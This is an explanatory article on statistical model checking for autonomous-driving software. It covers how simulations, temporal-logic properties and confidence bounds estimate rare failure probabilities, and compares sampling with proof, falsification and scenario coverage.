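# Statistical model checking of autonomous-vehicle safety: measuring rare failures by simulation

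## What does statistical model checking do with a driving system?

Statistical model checking estimates how often a system that involves chance breaks a rule. Engineers run the system many times in a randomised simulation, check each run against a precisely written property, and estimate the probability of a violation from the count, with a stated margin of error. For a car, they might measure how often its software lets the gap to another vehicle fall below two metres in heavy traffic.

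Statistical model checking falls between ordinary testing and model checking. Ordinary testing tries a limited number of chosen cases and gives no figure for how far to trust the outcome. Model checking explores every state that a mathematical model of the system can reach, so it can prove that a fault never occurs. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, and nobody can explore them all for a car in traffic. *Improvements in Statistical Model Checking* (Parmentier, 2025) describes the statistical version as giving up the certainty of a complete search in exchange for probabilistic guarantees, which are far easier to reach.

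### Two kinds of driving software

An advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS), such as automatic emergency braking, helps a human who remains responsible for the driving. An automated driving system (ADS) does the whole driving task itself, though sometimes only under set conditions, such as on certain roads or below a certain speed. The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5 and uses the term ADS only for levels 3 to 5. At level 3, a human must still be ready to take over on request.

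Engineers can apply statistical model checking to either kind, but the simulations differ. Whether emergency braking prevents a crash depends partly on what the human does in the same second, so the simulation needs a model of the human driver, including reaction time. An ADS mostly removes that difficulty, but it has to handle everything the human used to, which is harder to simulate. *Statistical Model Checking Applied on Perception and Decision-making Systems for Autonomous Driving* (Quilbeuf, Barbier and colleagues, 2018) studies an ADS at simulated road junctions. It describes such a vehicle as hard to validate because it meets more varied and complex scenarios than an ADAS does and because its subsystems interact constantly.

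The piece of software whose safety is in question, whether a whole ADS or one component of it, is the system under test.

### What the simulator varies and what it records

A driving simulator computes, in small time steps, where every vehicle is and what the car's sensors would register. To make it useful for statistics, engineers let some of its inputs vary at random from run to run. Quilbeuf and colleagues simulated a four-way crossroads and randomly chose the other vehicle's class, starting position and starting speed for each run. They could also add Gaussian noise to the readings of the simulated lidars (laser range sensors) to match the uncertainty of real ones. *Statistical Model-Checking for Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation* tests a C++ controller in a traffic jam and uses a stochastic Petri net, a model in which events occur at random times, to generate the unpredictable behaviour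 of the surrounding drivers.

Picchiami's *On Optimizing Simulation-Based Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems via Statistical Model Checking* gives a general version of this, in which a scenario is a list of numbers and the environment is a probability distribution over such lists. If the system under test is deterministic, the same list always produces the same run, and the only randomness is in which list is drawn. Some driving software adds randomness of its own. The decision-making system that Quilbeuf and colleagues checked plans its moves with a stochastic solver, which is one reason they thought it needed many simulations.

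Every random choice in the model needs a probability. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, warn that the technique does not work on models that mix random choices with choices that have no assigned probability. Suppose engineers know that the driver ahead may brake suddenly but have no idea how often. The model does not define a probability of a crash until someone assigns a probability to the braking, and the estimated crash probability then depends on that figure.

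Each run produces a trace, which is a sequence of states recorded one per time step. Each state holds the quantities of interest, such as speeds, positions and the gap to the nearest vehicle. A simulated trace can also hold facts that the car cannot know. For example, Quilbeuf and colleagues checked a perception system that outputs the probability of a collision one, two and three seconds ahead. Alongside that output, they recorded whether a collision would happen if everything kept its current speed. Their property required the system's probability to be high when a collision would happen and low when it would not.

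### The loop

With a simulator and a property in hand, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The simulator draws a fresh scenario and runs the system under test through it.
2. The simulator passes the resulting trace to a property checker.
3. The property checker returns one of two verdicts, satisfied or violated.
4. A statistical algorithm adds the verdict to its tally and compares the tally with the accuracy that the user set at the start.
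5. If the accuracy is sufficient, the algorithm stops and reports its result. Otherwise it starts another run.

Some algorithms compute the number of runs in advance, so step 5 is only a count. Others decide when to stop as the results come in.

The statistics are valid only if the runs are independent and all come from the same distribution. An engineer who patches the software partway through has to restart the count, because the patch can change that distribution. The method does not use the internals of the system under test, so a neural network is no harder to check than a few lines of hand-written code, provided that it runs in the simulator. Because the runs are independent, many computers can share them.

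A recent example from the University of California, Berkeley is *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026). It tested a neural driving policy that comes with the MetaDrive simulator on road layouts built from straights, intersections, roundabouts and curves, with varying starting speeds and headings. One property forbade the car to stay below a slow-speed threshold for more than three consecutive time steps. On a straight followed by an intersection, 675 of 1,000 traces satisfied it. On a straight, a roundabout and a curve, 431 did. These scores are poor, but the policy had not been trained to meet this property and served as a placeholder for demonstrating the method.

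### Writing the property down

A computer cannot check "drives safely". It can check a formula in bounded linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over a limited time. The building blocks are comparisons on a single state, such as "gap ≥ 2", which the user joins with *and*, *or* and *not*. Temporal operators then extend them over time:

- G[0,t] φ ("always"): φ holds at every moment of the next t seconds.
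- F[0,t] φ ("eventually"): φ holds at some moment within the next t seconds.
- φ U[0,t] ψ ("until"): ψ comes true within t seconds, and φ holds at every moment before that.

For example, an invented rule might require the gap to the vehicle ahead to stay at least 2 metres for 30 seconds, which is written G[0,30] (gap ≥ 2). The table gives the gap in two made-up runs, showing one state every five seconds, though a real trace would hold many states per second.

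| Time (s) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in run A (m) | 18 | 14 | 9 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 6 | 11 |
| Gap in run B (m) | 18 | 13 | 7 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 5 | 12 |

Run A satisfies the property. Run B violates it at 20 seconds, and the recovery afterwards doesn't change that result, so the simulator could have skipped the last ten seconds.

Operators can also be nested. Quilbeuf and colleagues give the example of passenger comfort, where a fixed limit on acceleration is too crude and a better rule would let the car exceed it briefly. With invented numbers, such a rule could be written G[0,30] (acceleration > 3 ⇒ F[0,1] acceleration ≤ 3), which means that whenever acceleration goes above 3 metres per second squared, it comes back down within a second. Checking this rule requires a 31-second trace, because an excess at second 30 has until second 31 to end.

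The time bounds are needed because each run has to produce a verdict after a finite time. Without a deadline, no finite run could violate the rule "the car eventually reaches its destination", because the car might still arrive later.

### How close a run came

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't record how close a run came to violating the formula. A run in which the gap shrank to 2.01 metres counts the same as one in which it never went below 50 metres. Signal temporal logic, a close relative of bounded linear temporal logic for quantities that vary continuously, can also evaluate a formula as a number for each trace. This number, the robustness, works as a signed distance to violation.

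The calculation follows the structure of the formula. The score of a comparison such as "gap ≥ 2" is its margin, gap minus 2. *Not* flips the sign, *and* takes the smaller of two scores, and *or* takes the larger. "Always" takes the lowest score in its time window, and "eventually" takes the highest. For the two runs above, the robustness is the smallest gap minus 2 metres, which is +1.1 for run A and −0.6 for run B. A trace with a positive score satisfies the property, and a trace with a negative score violates it. A score of exactly zero can occur in either case.

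Robustness records only the worst moment of a run, so a dip to 1.4 metres that lasts a tenth of a second scores the same as one that lasts ten seconds. When a formula combines a distance with a speed, the result depends on how the engineer scales metres against metres per second. Robustness also isn't a probability of failure. If every run in a fleet scores +0.1, there have been no violations. Methods that search for failures or steer simulations towards them rely on robustness as a guide because it shows which violation-free runs came close to a violation.

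### "What is the probability?" and "Is it below a limit?"

The statistical algorithm in the loop can answer either of two questions, and they need different mathematics.

Estimation answers "what is the probability?" In its simplest form, plain Monte Carlo, the algorithm divides the number of satisfying traces by the number of all traces. Call the true probability p and the estimate p̂. The user picks a margin ε and a risk δ, and the algorithm does enough runs to guarantee that

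Pr(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

The estimate lies within ε of the true value except with probability at most δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, 1,000 runs put an estimate such as Berkeley's 0.675 within about 0.043 of the true value with 95% confidence. That margin is good enough for a property that fails about a third of the time. It is far too wide for a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs, and the number of runs needed for a useful margin rises steeply as failures get rarer.

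Hypothesis testing checks whether the probability of failure is below a limit, without having to estimate how far below. The test can fail a system that meets the limit or pass one that does not, and the user sets bounds, α and β, on the probabilities of these two errors. When the true probability is almost exactly at the limit, no reasonable number of runs can show which side it is on. Younes and Simmons addressed this in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (2002) by defining an indifference region around the limit, inside which the user accepts either answer.

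They used a test due to the statistician Abraham Wald, which decides after every run whether to go on. Suppose that at most 10% of runs may violate the property, with an indifference region from 5% to 15% and both error bounds at 5%. The test keeps one number: the probability of the results so far if the violation rate is 15%, divided by their probability if the rate is 5%. The number starts at 1. Each clean run multiplies it by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895, and each violation multiplies it by 0.15/0.05, which is 3. If it drops to 0.05/0.95 (about 0.053) or lower, the system passes. If it reaches 0.95/0.05, which is 19, the system fails. A car that never violates the property passes after 27 runs, and one that violates it in its first three is out at once. Each violation in between costs about ten extra clean runs. (Readers who look up the test should take care: Younes and Simmons, and later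 Legay and Delahaye, printed the two acceptance rules the wrong way round.)

Kim, Kim and Kim's *Statistical Model Checking for Safety Critical Hybrid Systems* applied such tests to a car's fuel controller with randomly failing sensors. The property was that the fuel rate never stays at zero for a full second within 100 seconds, since the engine would then stop. With the most frequent faults and error bounds of 10%, Wald's test accepted that the property holds with probability at least 0.7 after an average of 34 runs, and rejected that it holds with probability at least 0.9 after an average of 108. A plan that fixes the number of runs in advance needed 386 and 161 runs, respectively. The tests therefore placed the probability between 0.7 and 0.9. That is enough for a pass mark, but an engineer who wants to compare two versions of the software, or use the probability in a larger risk calculation,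 needs an estimate of it.

### Where the method came from

Both questions date from the first years of the method. In 2002, Younes and Simmons wanted to check systems too complex for the numerical techniques of the time, and their procedure required only a way to generate sample runs. Two years later, Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004) turned to estimation in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, using a number of runs that the user can compute beforehand. On a standard puzzle about philosophers who share forks at a dinner table, the exact checker PRISM ran out of memory at 30 philosophers, while their sampling tool handled 100. In the same year, *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems* by Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2004) addressed systems already in service, which engineers can watch but not restart at will. Its algorithm works on a fixed set of traces,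 reports how strong the evidence is, and may return "don't know". Younes found this solution incorrect and offered another in *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems*, adding that anyone who can simulate the system is better off with the 2002 approach, which controls the risk of a wrong answer. That advice applies to a driving simulator, which produces runs on demand, while an archive of recorded drives is closer to the case Sen and colleagues considered. Parmentier lists twelve academic tools that grew out of this work, including Plasma Lab, which researchers have since used on driving systems.

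## Why sample rather than prove safety or search for failures?

Instead of sampling, engineers can try to prove that driving software never causes a crash, search for inputs that lead to one, or test it in a list of traffic situations. These methods are better than sampling for some purposes, but engineers can't use them to find out how often software as complex as a driving system fails.

### Proof needs a small enough model

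Reachability analysis extends model checking to continuous quantities such as speed. It computes a region that contains every state the system could reach, then checks that the region contains no unsafe state. Either method can prove that no combination of inputs causes a collision in the model, which no number of test runs can do.

Proving safety is difficult because traffic models can have so many states. Suppose a model describes each vehicle by its speed and its positions along and across the road, with 100 possible values for each. One vehicle then has a million possible states, and each additional vehicle multiplies the total by a million, so six vehicles have 10³⁶. *Distributed Parametric and Statistical Model Checking* (Legay, 2011) reports that symbolic model checking, which handles large sets of states at once, has coped with more than 10²⁰ states. For exhaustive methods that compute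 probabilities, *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (2012) gives a typical limit of about 10⁸. Both figures are old, but in this example a computer a million times more powerful could handle only one more vehicle.

Neural networks make safety harder to prove. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that engineers can prove properties of small networks by analysing their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this. An engineer can substitute a simpler model for the network, but the proof then applies only to that model.

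### Why the number of runs doesn't grow with the number of variables

Each simulation run either satisfies or violates the safety property, however many vehicles the simulator contains. The runs therefore behave like repeated tosses of a biased coin that lands on "violated" with unknown probability p. After N runs, the standard error of the estimate of p is √(p(1 − p)/N), which does not depend on the number of states. Similarly, an opinion poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people is about as accurate for a country of 300 million as for a city of 300,000.

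Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of runs for a margin ε and a risk δ:

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Estimating a failure probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs, however many variables the model has. Extra variables can still make each run slower, and very rare failures require a much smaller margin and therefore many more runs.

Sampling never yields certainty. The estimate may be wrong by more than ε, and even if it is correct, a car with a tiny failure probability can still fail. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% takes about four times as many runs, the same increase needed to halve the margin ε. Certainty is probably unavailable for a car in traffic anyway, since other drivers can cause collisions that no software could avoid. Lee (2018) makes this point about autonomous driving in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, and concludes that engineers need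 to know which failures are likely as well as whether any can occur. Proof remains the better tool for a rule that must hold without exception in a small component, such as never applying the brake and the accelerator together.

### Searching for failures

Falsification uses an algorithm to search for failures. The algorithm runs the simulator, measures how close the run came to a violation (often using robustness), adjusts inputs such as when a pedestrian steps out, and repeats until a run fails. Because each run guides the next, falsification can find a rare failure in far fewer runs than random driving.

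Adaptive stress testing, the method in Lee's paper, searches for the most likely failure. At every time step, a learning algorithm picks a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a swerve by another car, and its reward is the logarithm of that disturbance's probability. If the run ends without a failure, the algorithm receives a large penalty. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the run with the highest total reward is the most probable one that ends in failure. Lee applied the method to an aircraft collision avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars.

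The total probability of failure can be much higher than the probability of the most likely failure. Suppose the most likely failing run has a probability of one in a billion, and 100,000 other failing runs are each a tenth as likely. The total probability of failure is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher. The search may also keep finding the same types of failure. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tends to do this and to pick situations where failure is unavoidable. They found a wider range of useful failures by building knowledge of driving into the search. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) note in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that falsification methods in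 general tend to converge on a single failure.

Counting the failures that a search finds doesn't give a failure rate. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) reports results from two search tools. AV-Fuzzer generated 192 accidents, but surrounding vehicles caused 151 of them. DoppelTest generated 330 scenarios with 52 accidents, but only four of the accidents were distinct and the other 48 were variations on them.

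A falsification search that finds no failures may have missed the dangerous inputs, and there is no general way to convert that result into a failure probability. Random sampling does allow such an inference. After 300 runs without a failure, a failure probability of 1% or more is implausible, because it would produce such a streak less than 5% of the time. Sampling can also provide examples of failures, since it records any violations that occur. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating the failure probability also yields failing inputs and the most likely failure. That holds only if the runs include failures, so it makes sense to use falsification while the software still has faults that a search can find, and to estimate the probability afterwards.

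### Covering a list of scenarios

Another approach is to list the situations a car may meet and test each one. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta (2025), in *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, did this for a highway with two other cars. They divided the space around the tested car into eight cells and defined a scenario by the cells that the other cars occupy at one moment and at a later one, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 scenarios. They chose 144 of these and used a model checker, working on a much simplified model, to find manoeuvres that would lead to each. They then ran each one in the CARLA driving simulator in four kinds of weather and from three starting arrangements, which made 1,728 runs per driving system.

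With Interfuser, an openly available AI driving system, 90 of the 144 scenarios played out as planned in at least one run, and in 32 of those Interfuser hit a car in front. It crashed in 253 of the 1,728 runs, or 15%. But this isn't a crash rate, because the test set gives night rain the same weight as clear noon and weights every starting arrangement equally. At clear noon, Interfuser crashed in 44 of 144 runs when the other cars started four metres behind it and in 10 of 144 when they started four metres ahead. Depending on how common each arrangement is, its crash rate in these clear-noon scenarios could be anywhere from 7% to 31%. Testing all 4,096 scenarios would not remove this uncertainty, because it would not measure how common each arrangement is.

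Coverage does help with situations that random sampling seldom reaches. Li and colleagues point out that CARLA's ten built-in maps contain only two roundabouts, so a tester who picks routes at random will learn little about roundabouts. Coverage also helps when there is no probability model to sample from.

### QuantiVA: part proof, part sampling

QuantiVA (2025) combines a proof with a statistical guarantee. Its developers describe a traffic scenario by up to a dozen parameters, including the speed of another car, the fog density and the height of the sun. The property they checked is that the tested car never comes within 0.2 metres of another road user. The method has four steps:

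1. Run the driving system in the simulator at randomly chosen parameter values and record the smallest distance in each run.
2. Train a small neural network to predict that distance from the parameters.
3. Use the samples to calculate a margin λ such that, with 99.9% confidence, the network's prediction is off by more than λ for at most 1% of the parameter space.
4. Use a verification tool to check whether the network's prediction minus λ stays above 0.2 metres for every parameter value.

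If the check in step 4 succeeds, the scenario gets the stronger of two labels, "PAC-model safe" (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). If the check fails but no sample violated the property, the scenario is only "PAC safe", which means that with 99.9% confidence at least 99% of the parameter space is safe. About 690 random runs with no violations would justify that weaker claim without a neural network. A scenario with a failing sample counts as unsafe.

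When QuantiVA can't establish the stronger label, it finds the parameter that most influences the predicted distance, halves that parameter's range and repeats the procedure on each half. In one emergency-braking scenario with Interfuser, splitting the range of sun heights reduced λ from 8.21 to 1.32, which was enough to give one half the stronger label.

Interfuser earned one of the two labels in emergency braking, in following a pedestrian and at one of two pedestrian crossings. It failed at the other crossing, when another car cut in, and when another car ran a red light. At the failed crossing, the split left 591 failing samples in one half and 144 in the other, so engineers can see where to look. Where the margin λ was unusually large, the developers found that Interfuser was stopping for red lights that were much too far away and, in one place, for a red light that did not exist. Because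 a stopped car rarely hits anything, a test that checks only for collisions would miss both faults.

The developers then ran a genetic algorithm, a form of falsification, for up to 14 days per scenario. It found no failures where Interfuser had the stronger label for the whole scenario. In one pedestrian-following scenario that was only "PAC safe" as a whole, it found six, all outside the region with the stronger label. These failures do not contradict the guarantee, which allows up to 1% of the parameter space to be unsafe. But 1% is a very loose standard for a car, and it is a share of the parameter space, which QuantiVA samples evenly, not of real drives. Simulation took an average of about 390 hours per scenario, 99.98% of the total time. When the developers tried a busier scene with more road users, the time per run rose from about two minutes to three, so the extra variables slowed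 the simulation but not drastically.

### Can one hard test stand for many easy ones?

Much of scenario testing relies on the assumption that a system that passes a hard test will also pass easier ones, just as a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 20. Li and colleagues examined whether this is true of driving software. They compare test methods on effectiveness, meaning how quickly, cheaply and completely a method finds defects, and on validity, meaning whether its verdicts are right. A method can wrongly reject a car by putting it in a situation that no car could handle, or wrongly accept one that passed by luck.

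To avoid both errors, they rank tests by difficulty. One test is at least as hard as another if every response that is safe in the first is also safe in the second. For merges, lane changes and junctions, they can calculate the hardest test that a car could pass, given how fast it brakes and accelerates. Software that passes this test should also pass all the easier ones if it has two properties. Rationality means that software which passes a hard test also passes easier ones. Determinacy means that software which completes a manoeuvre safely would also complete it safely if started from any point along the way.

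Li and colleagues tested eight open driving systems, including Interfuser. Five lacked rationality. All eight lacked determinacy when accelerating, and seven lacked it when braking. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when it began braking at that speed than when it was already braking from 30. LMDrive merged safely ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point, but waited when the researchers added a second car behind the first, 45 metres from the merge point.

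These results are evidence against any method that infers success in one situation from success in another. Sampling does not rely on such inferences, but its runs must begin realistically. For software like Apollo, a run that begins at 27.5 metres per second just after the software starts may differ from a longer drive that reaches the same speed.

Li and colleagues are also sceptical of statistics based on distance driven, because a car can travel a long way without meeting a conflict. In one of their examples, a car merges onto a main road at the same speed as an approaching car and ignores it. The cars collide only if their distances from the merge point differ by 10 metres or less. If the other car is equally likely to be anywhere along a 200-metre stretch centred on the matching position, the careless car passes a single test nine times out of ten. In 1,000 random runs, though, it would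 crash about 100 times. Luck has little effect on a sample that large, provided that conflicts are as common in the sample as on the road. Li and colleagues object that many published evaluations never justify this assumption, and that objection is harder to answer. They conclude that no current method can guarantee the failure rate they think driving requires, around 10⁻⁸ per hour, unless designers make the software rational and determinate.

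### Choices without probabilities

Legay and Delahaye warned that sampling does not suit models with nondeterminism, meaning choices that have no assigned probabilities. If the chance of a crash at a junction is 0.001 when the other driver always gives way and 0.2 when that driver never does, a model that leaves the driver's choice open allows any crash probability in between. A Markov decision process is the usual way to represent a mixture of random and unresolved choices. A rule that settles every unresolved choice is called a scheduler, and each scheduler has its own crash probability. For a small model, an exhaustive checker can compute the highest and lowest of these probabilities, which is an advantage over sampling.

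One reply is to sample the schedulers too. *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) represents each scheduler by the seed of a random number generator, so a computer can try many without storing them. Each scheduler gets its own simulation runs, and the confidence bounds have to be stricter than usual, because among 1,000 schedulers with a 5% risk of error each, about 50 estimates would be wrong by chance. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) improves on this by concentrating the runs on the most promising schedulers. But if only one scheduler in a million is dangerous, random draws will probably miss it. As with falsification, the worst result found is therefore only a lower limit on the true worst case.

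For driving, it is simpler to estimate the missing probabilities from traffic data and repeat the calculation with higher and lower values. If the result barely changes, the uncertainty in those estimates doesn't matter much. If it varies from 0.001 to 0.2, the engineers should report that range.

### What an average hides

Suppose that one drive in 10,000 involves a cyclist hidden behind a bus, and that the software hits the cyclist every time but never fails otherwise. Its failure probability is one in 10,000, the same as that of software with a one-in-10,000 chance of failing on any drive. The estimate is correct in both cases, but engineers can't tell from it that the first system has a specific fault they could fix.

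The remedy is to estimate a probability for each type of scenario as well as for the whole mixture, but then the number of runs grows with the number of scenarios, which sampling was meant to avoid. Simulating each of the 4,096 highway scenarios above 18,445 times takes about 76 million runs, and adding a third car would multiply that by 64.

Pomalapally and colleagues reduce the amount of simulation needed by reusing runs. They simulated four basic road pieces 1,000 times each and combined the results to estimate probabilities for seven longer routes. For the rule against driving slowly for too long, every estimate was within 0.054 of the result from simulating the whole route. For another property, one estimate was off by 0.116 because the car's states at the end of one piece did not match the starting states used for the next. Pomalapally and colleagues also assume that the controller's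 actions depend only on the current state, which is hard to reconcile with the braking behaviour that Li and colleagues measured.

Engineers can also estimate something other than an average. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) extends the method to quantiles and to conditional value at risk, the average over the worst share of outcomes. Applied to the smallest gap in each run, for example, these measures would show how bad the worst 1% of drives are, but engineers would still have to examine those drives to find which situations they have in common.

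## Why does a rare failure take so many simulations to measure?

In plain Monte Carlo, nearly all the information comes from the runs that fail. If driving software fails in one run out of a million, then a million runs contain one failure on average, with a 37% chance of none. The estimate could easily be zero, or two or three times the true value. Engineers need a fair number of failures to get a usable estimate, and the rarer the failure, the more runs that takes.

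### Error relative to the probability

The same margin of error matters more when failures are rarer, so engineers divide the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/N), by p to get the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(pN)).

When p is small, 1 − p is almost 1, and the relative error is close to 1/√(pN). The product pN is the expected number of failures, so precision depends on how many failures the runs contain. A hundred failures give a relative error of 10%, and ten thousand give 1%.

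Solving for N gives the number of runs needed for a relative error r:

N = (1 − p)/(r²p).

For a relative error of 10%, the formula gives 9,900 runs if the failure probability p is 0.01, about a million if p is one in 10,000, and 100 million if p is one in a million. The number of runs grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables* (2022) points out that the formula is also hard to use in practice because it contains p, the number the engineer is trying to find.

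### One in a million, under three demands

Suppose the true failure probability is one in a million per run and the engineer wants 95% confidence. The number of runs needed depends greatly on what the engineer wants to establish.

**A guaranteed margin.** The estimate should lie within 10⁻⁷ of the truth, whatever the truth is. The Chernoff-Hoeffding bound, which gave 18,445 runs for a margin of 0.01, now gives

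N = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) = ln(40)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁴) ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁴.

**An interval of plus or minus 10%.** With several hundred failures, the estimate follows a bell curve closely, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. Setting 1.96 relative errors equal to 0.1 gives

N = 1.96²(1 − p)/(0.1²p) ≈ 3.8 × 10⁸.

**A limit, with no failure seen.** The engineer only wants to show that p is below one in a million. If p were at that limit, N runs would all be clean with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives

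N = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p ≈ 3.0 × 10⁶.

The guaranteed margin and the 10% interval describe the same precision, since 10% of one in a million is 10⁻⁷, yet the run counts differ by a factor of about 480,000. Most of this difference arises because the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound has to hold for every possible p, including one half, where the verdicts vary most from run to run. The variance of a single verdict is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at one half and about 0.000001 here, or 250,000 times smaller. The remaining factor of roughly two arises because the bound is loose even at one half. If the margin has to stay at a tenth of p, the bound requires a hundred times as many runs for a failure that is ten times rarer.

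This matters because the formula is a common default. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, surveyed the available tools and found that Plasma Lab uses it under the name Okamoto bound. They recommend against using it to estimate probabilities at all.

The test that allows no failures needs fewer simulations because it doesn't measure p. Three million simulations without a failure are about as likely if p is one in a billion as if p is zero. The drawback of using fewer simulations is that the test rejects a lot of good software. The table gives the chance of passing this test and a longer one that allows up to ten failures in 17 million runs. Software exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing either test.

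| True failures per million runs | Passes with 0 failures in 3 million runs | Passes with up to 10 failures in 17 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (at the limit) | 5% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 7% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 74% | over 99.9% |

Software that fails 0.9 times per million runs meets the limit, but the short test rejects it 93% of the time. To pass that test 95% of the time, software must fail about 58 times less often than the limit allows. A developer who expects to meet the limit only narrowly would need a much longer test than either of these tests.

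### Exact intervals

The textbook 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. If no run fails, the estimate and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point zero. For software that fails on average once in a million runs, this would happen in 37% of million-run experiments. Budde and colleagues class this interval, and several others that rest on the bell-curve approximation, as unsound because for some failure probabilities they exclude the true value more often than their stated confidence allows.

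The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids the approximation by using the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each possible number of failures. Its upper end is the value of p at which the probability of observing as many failures as were seen, or fewer, is 2.5%, and its lower end is the value at which the probability of observing that many or more is 2.5%. Whatever the true value of p, the interval contains it at least 95% of the time.

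If nothing is known about p beforehand, a margin of 0.01 takes 9,701 runs with this interval, instead of 18,445. The gain is much greater for rare failures, because the interval narrows when the observed failure rate is low. After 384 million runs with 384 failures, it extends from 0.90 to 1.11 failures per million, whereas the Chernoff-Hoeffding margin is about ±69 per million. But this precision still requires 384 failures, so the number of runs needed still grows as 1/p.

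### Stopping as soon as the evidence allows

A fixed plan can waste runs when the result is clear early. Wald's sequential test reduces this waste for pass-or-fail questions by using the results after every run to determine whether to continue. Suppose engineers want to pass software with at most 0.5 failures per million runs and reject software with 1 or more, with a 5% risk of error either way. A fixed plan takes about 31 million runs and passes the software if it fails at most 22 times. On average, Wald's test takes about 17 million runs if the true rate is 0.5 per million, about 14 million if it is 1 per million, and about 25 million in the worst case between them. Software that never fails passes after 5.9 million runs.

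The test saves roughly half the runs, but it still needs many because each clean run multiplies its running ratio by 0.9999995, and the ratio has to fall to about 0.053 for a pass. If the limits were ten times lower, each clean run would lower the ratio by about a tenth as much, and the run counts above would be ten times higher.

Recomputing a confidence interval for the failure probability after every run, and stopping as soon as it is narrow enough, breaks the interval's guarantee. The interval's width depends on the estimate, and an estimate that happens to be too low comes with an interval that is too narrow. The procedure therefore tends to stop when the estimate is too low, which makes the software look safer than it is. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, compare this procedure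 to repeating an experiment until the result looks right. They show that some stopping rules of this sort produce, with probability one, an interval that excludes the true value.

The zero-failure test has the same weakness if engineers may repeat it. Software exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt, but a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

A valid method has to divide its total risk of error, δ, among all the points at which it might stop. In Parmentier's general recipe, the check after run t may use a share δ/(t(t + 1)), so the first check gets half of δ, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the shares never add up to more than δ. The algorithm uses each share and a concentration inequality (a bound like Hoeffding's on how far an average strays from its true value) to compute a margin for the current estimate. It stops when the margin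 is small enough compared with the estimate.

The number of runs depends heavily on which inequality the algorithm uses. AdaSelect, an older algorithm of this type, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't account for the small variance of rare failures. When the probability, the margin and the risk were all one in a thousand, AdaSelect took about 20 million runs, compared with 3.8 million for the fixed formula. EBStop and Parmentier's new algorithm for rare events both use the variance observed so far. The table gives average run counts when the probability, the absolute margin and the risk are equal.

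| Probability, margin and risk | Fixed formula | EBStop | Parmentier's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.8 × 10⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁶ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 6.1 × 10¹⁰ | 2.3 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁷ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 7.3 × 10¹² | 3.5 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁸ |

In the last row, the new algorithm takes about 36,000 times fewer runs than the fixed formula. Its run count still rises about twelvefold with each row, tenfold because failures become rarer and a little more because the permitted risk also shrinks. The margin of error in this comparison is also wide, since an estimate of one in a million, give or take one in a million, is not very informative.

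With a tighter margin, adaptive stopping takes more runs than it ideally should. For a probability of 0.001, a margin of 0.0001 and a risk of 0.1%, EBStop took about 10 million runs and Parmentier's algorithm took 16 million, compared with 380 million for the fixed formula. By the bell-curve calculation, an engineer who already knew the probability could plan for about 1.1 million runs.

Kueffner and colleagues use confidence sequences, series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated confidence, so sampling can stop at any time without losing that guarantee. Their tool needed 50 times fewer samples on average than earlier tools. That comparison was on Markov decision processes, where the algorithm has to learn many separate transition probabilities, so it does not suggest a similar reduction for counting collisions.

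### Why the 1/p growth remains

*An unbiased estimate for the probability of heads on a coin* (Huber, 2013) comes close to the ideal by fixing the number of failures instead of the number of runs. The method runs simulations until k failures have occurred, draws a random waiting time with an average of 1 for each run, and estimates p as k − 1 divided by the sum of these times. The random times make the distribution of the relative error exactly the same for every p, so the engineer can choose k without knowing p. A relative error of at most 10% with 95% confidence takes 388 failures, and hence 388/p runs on average.

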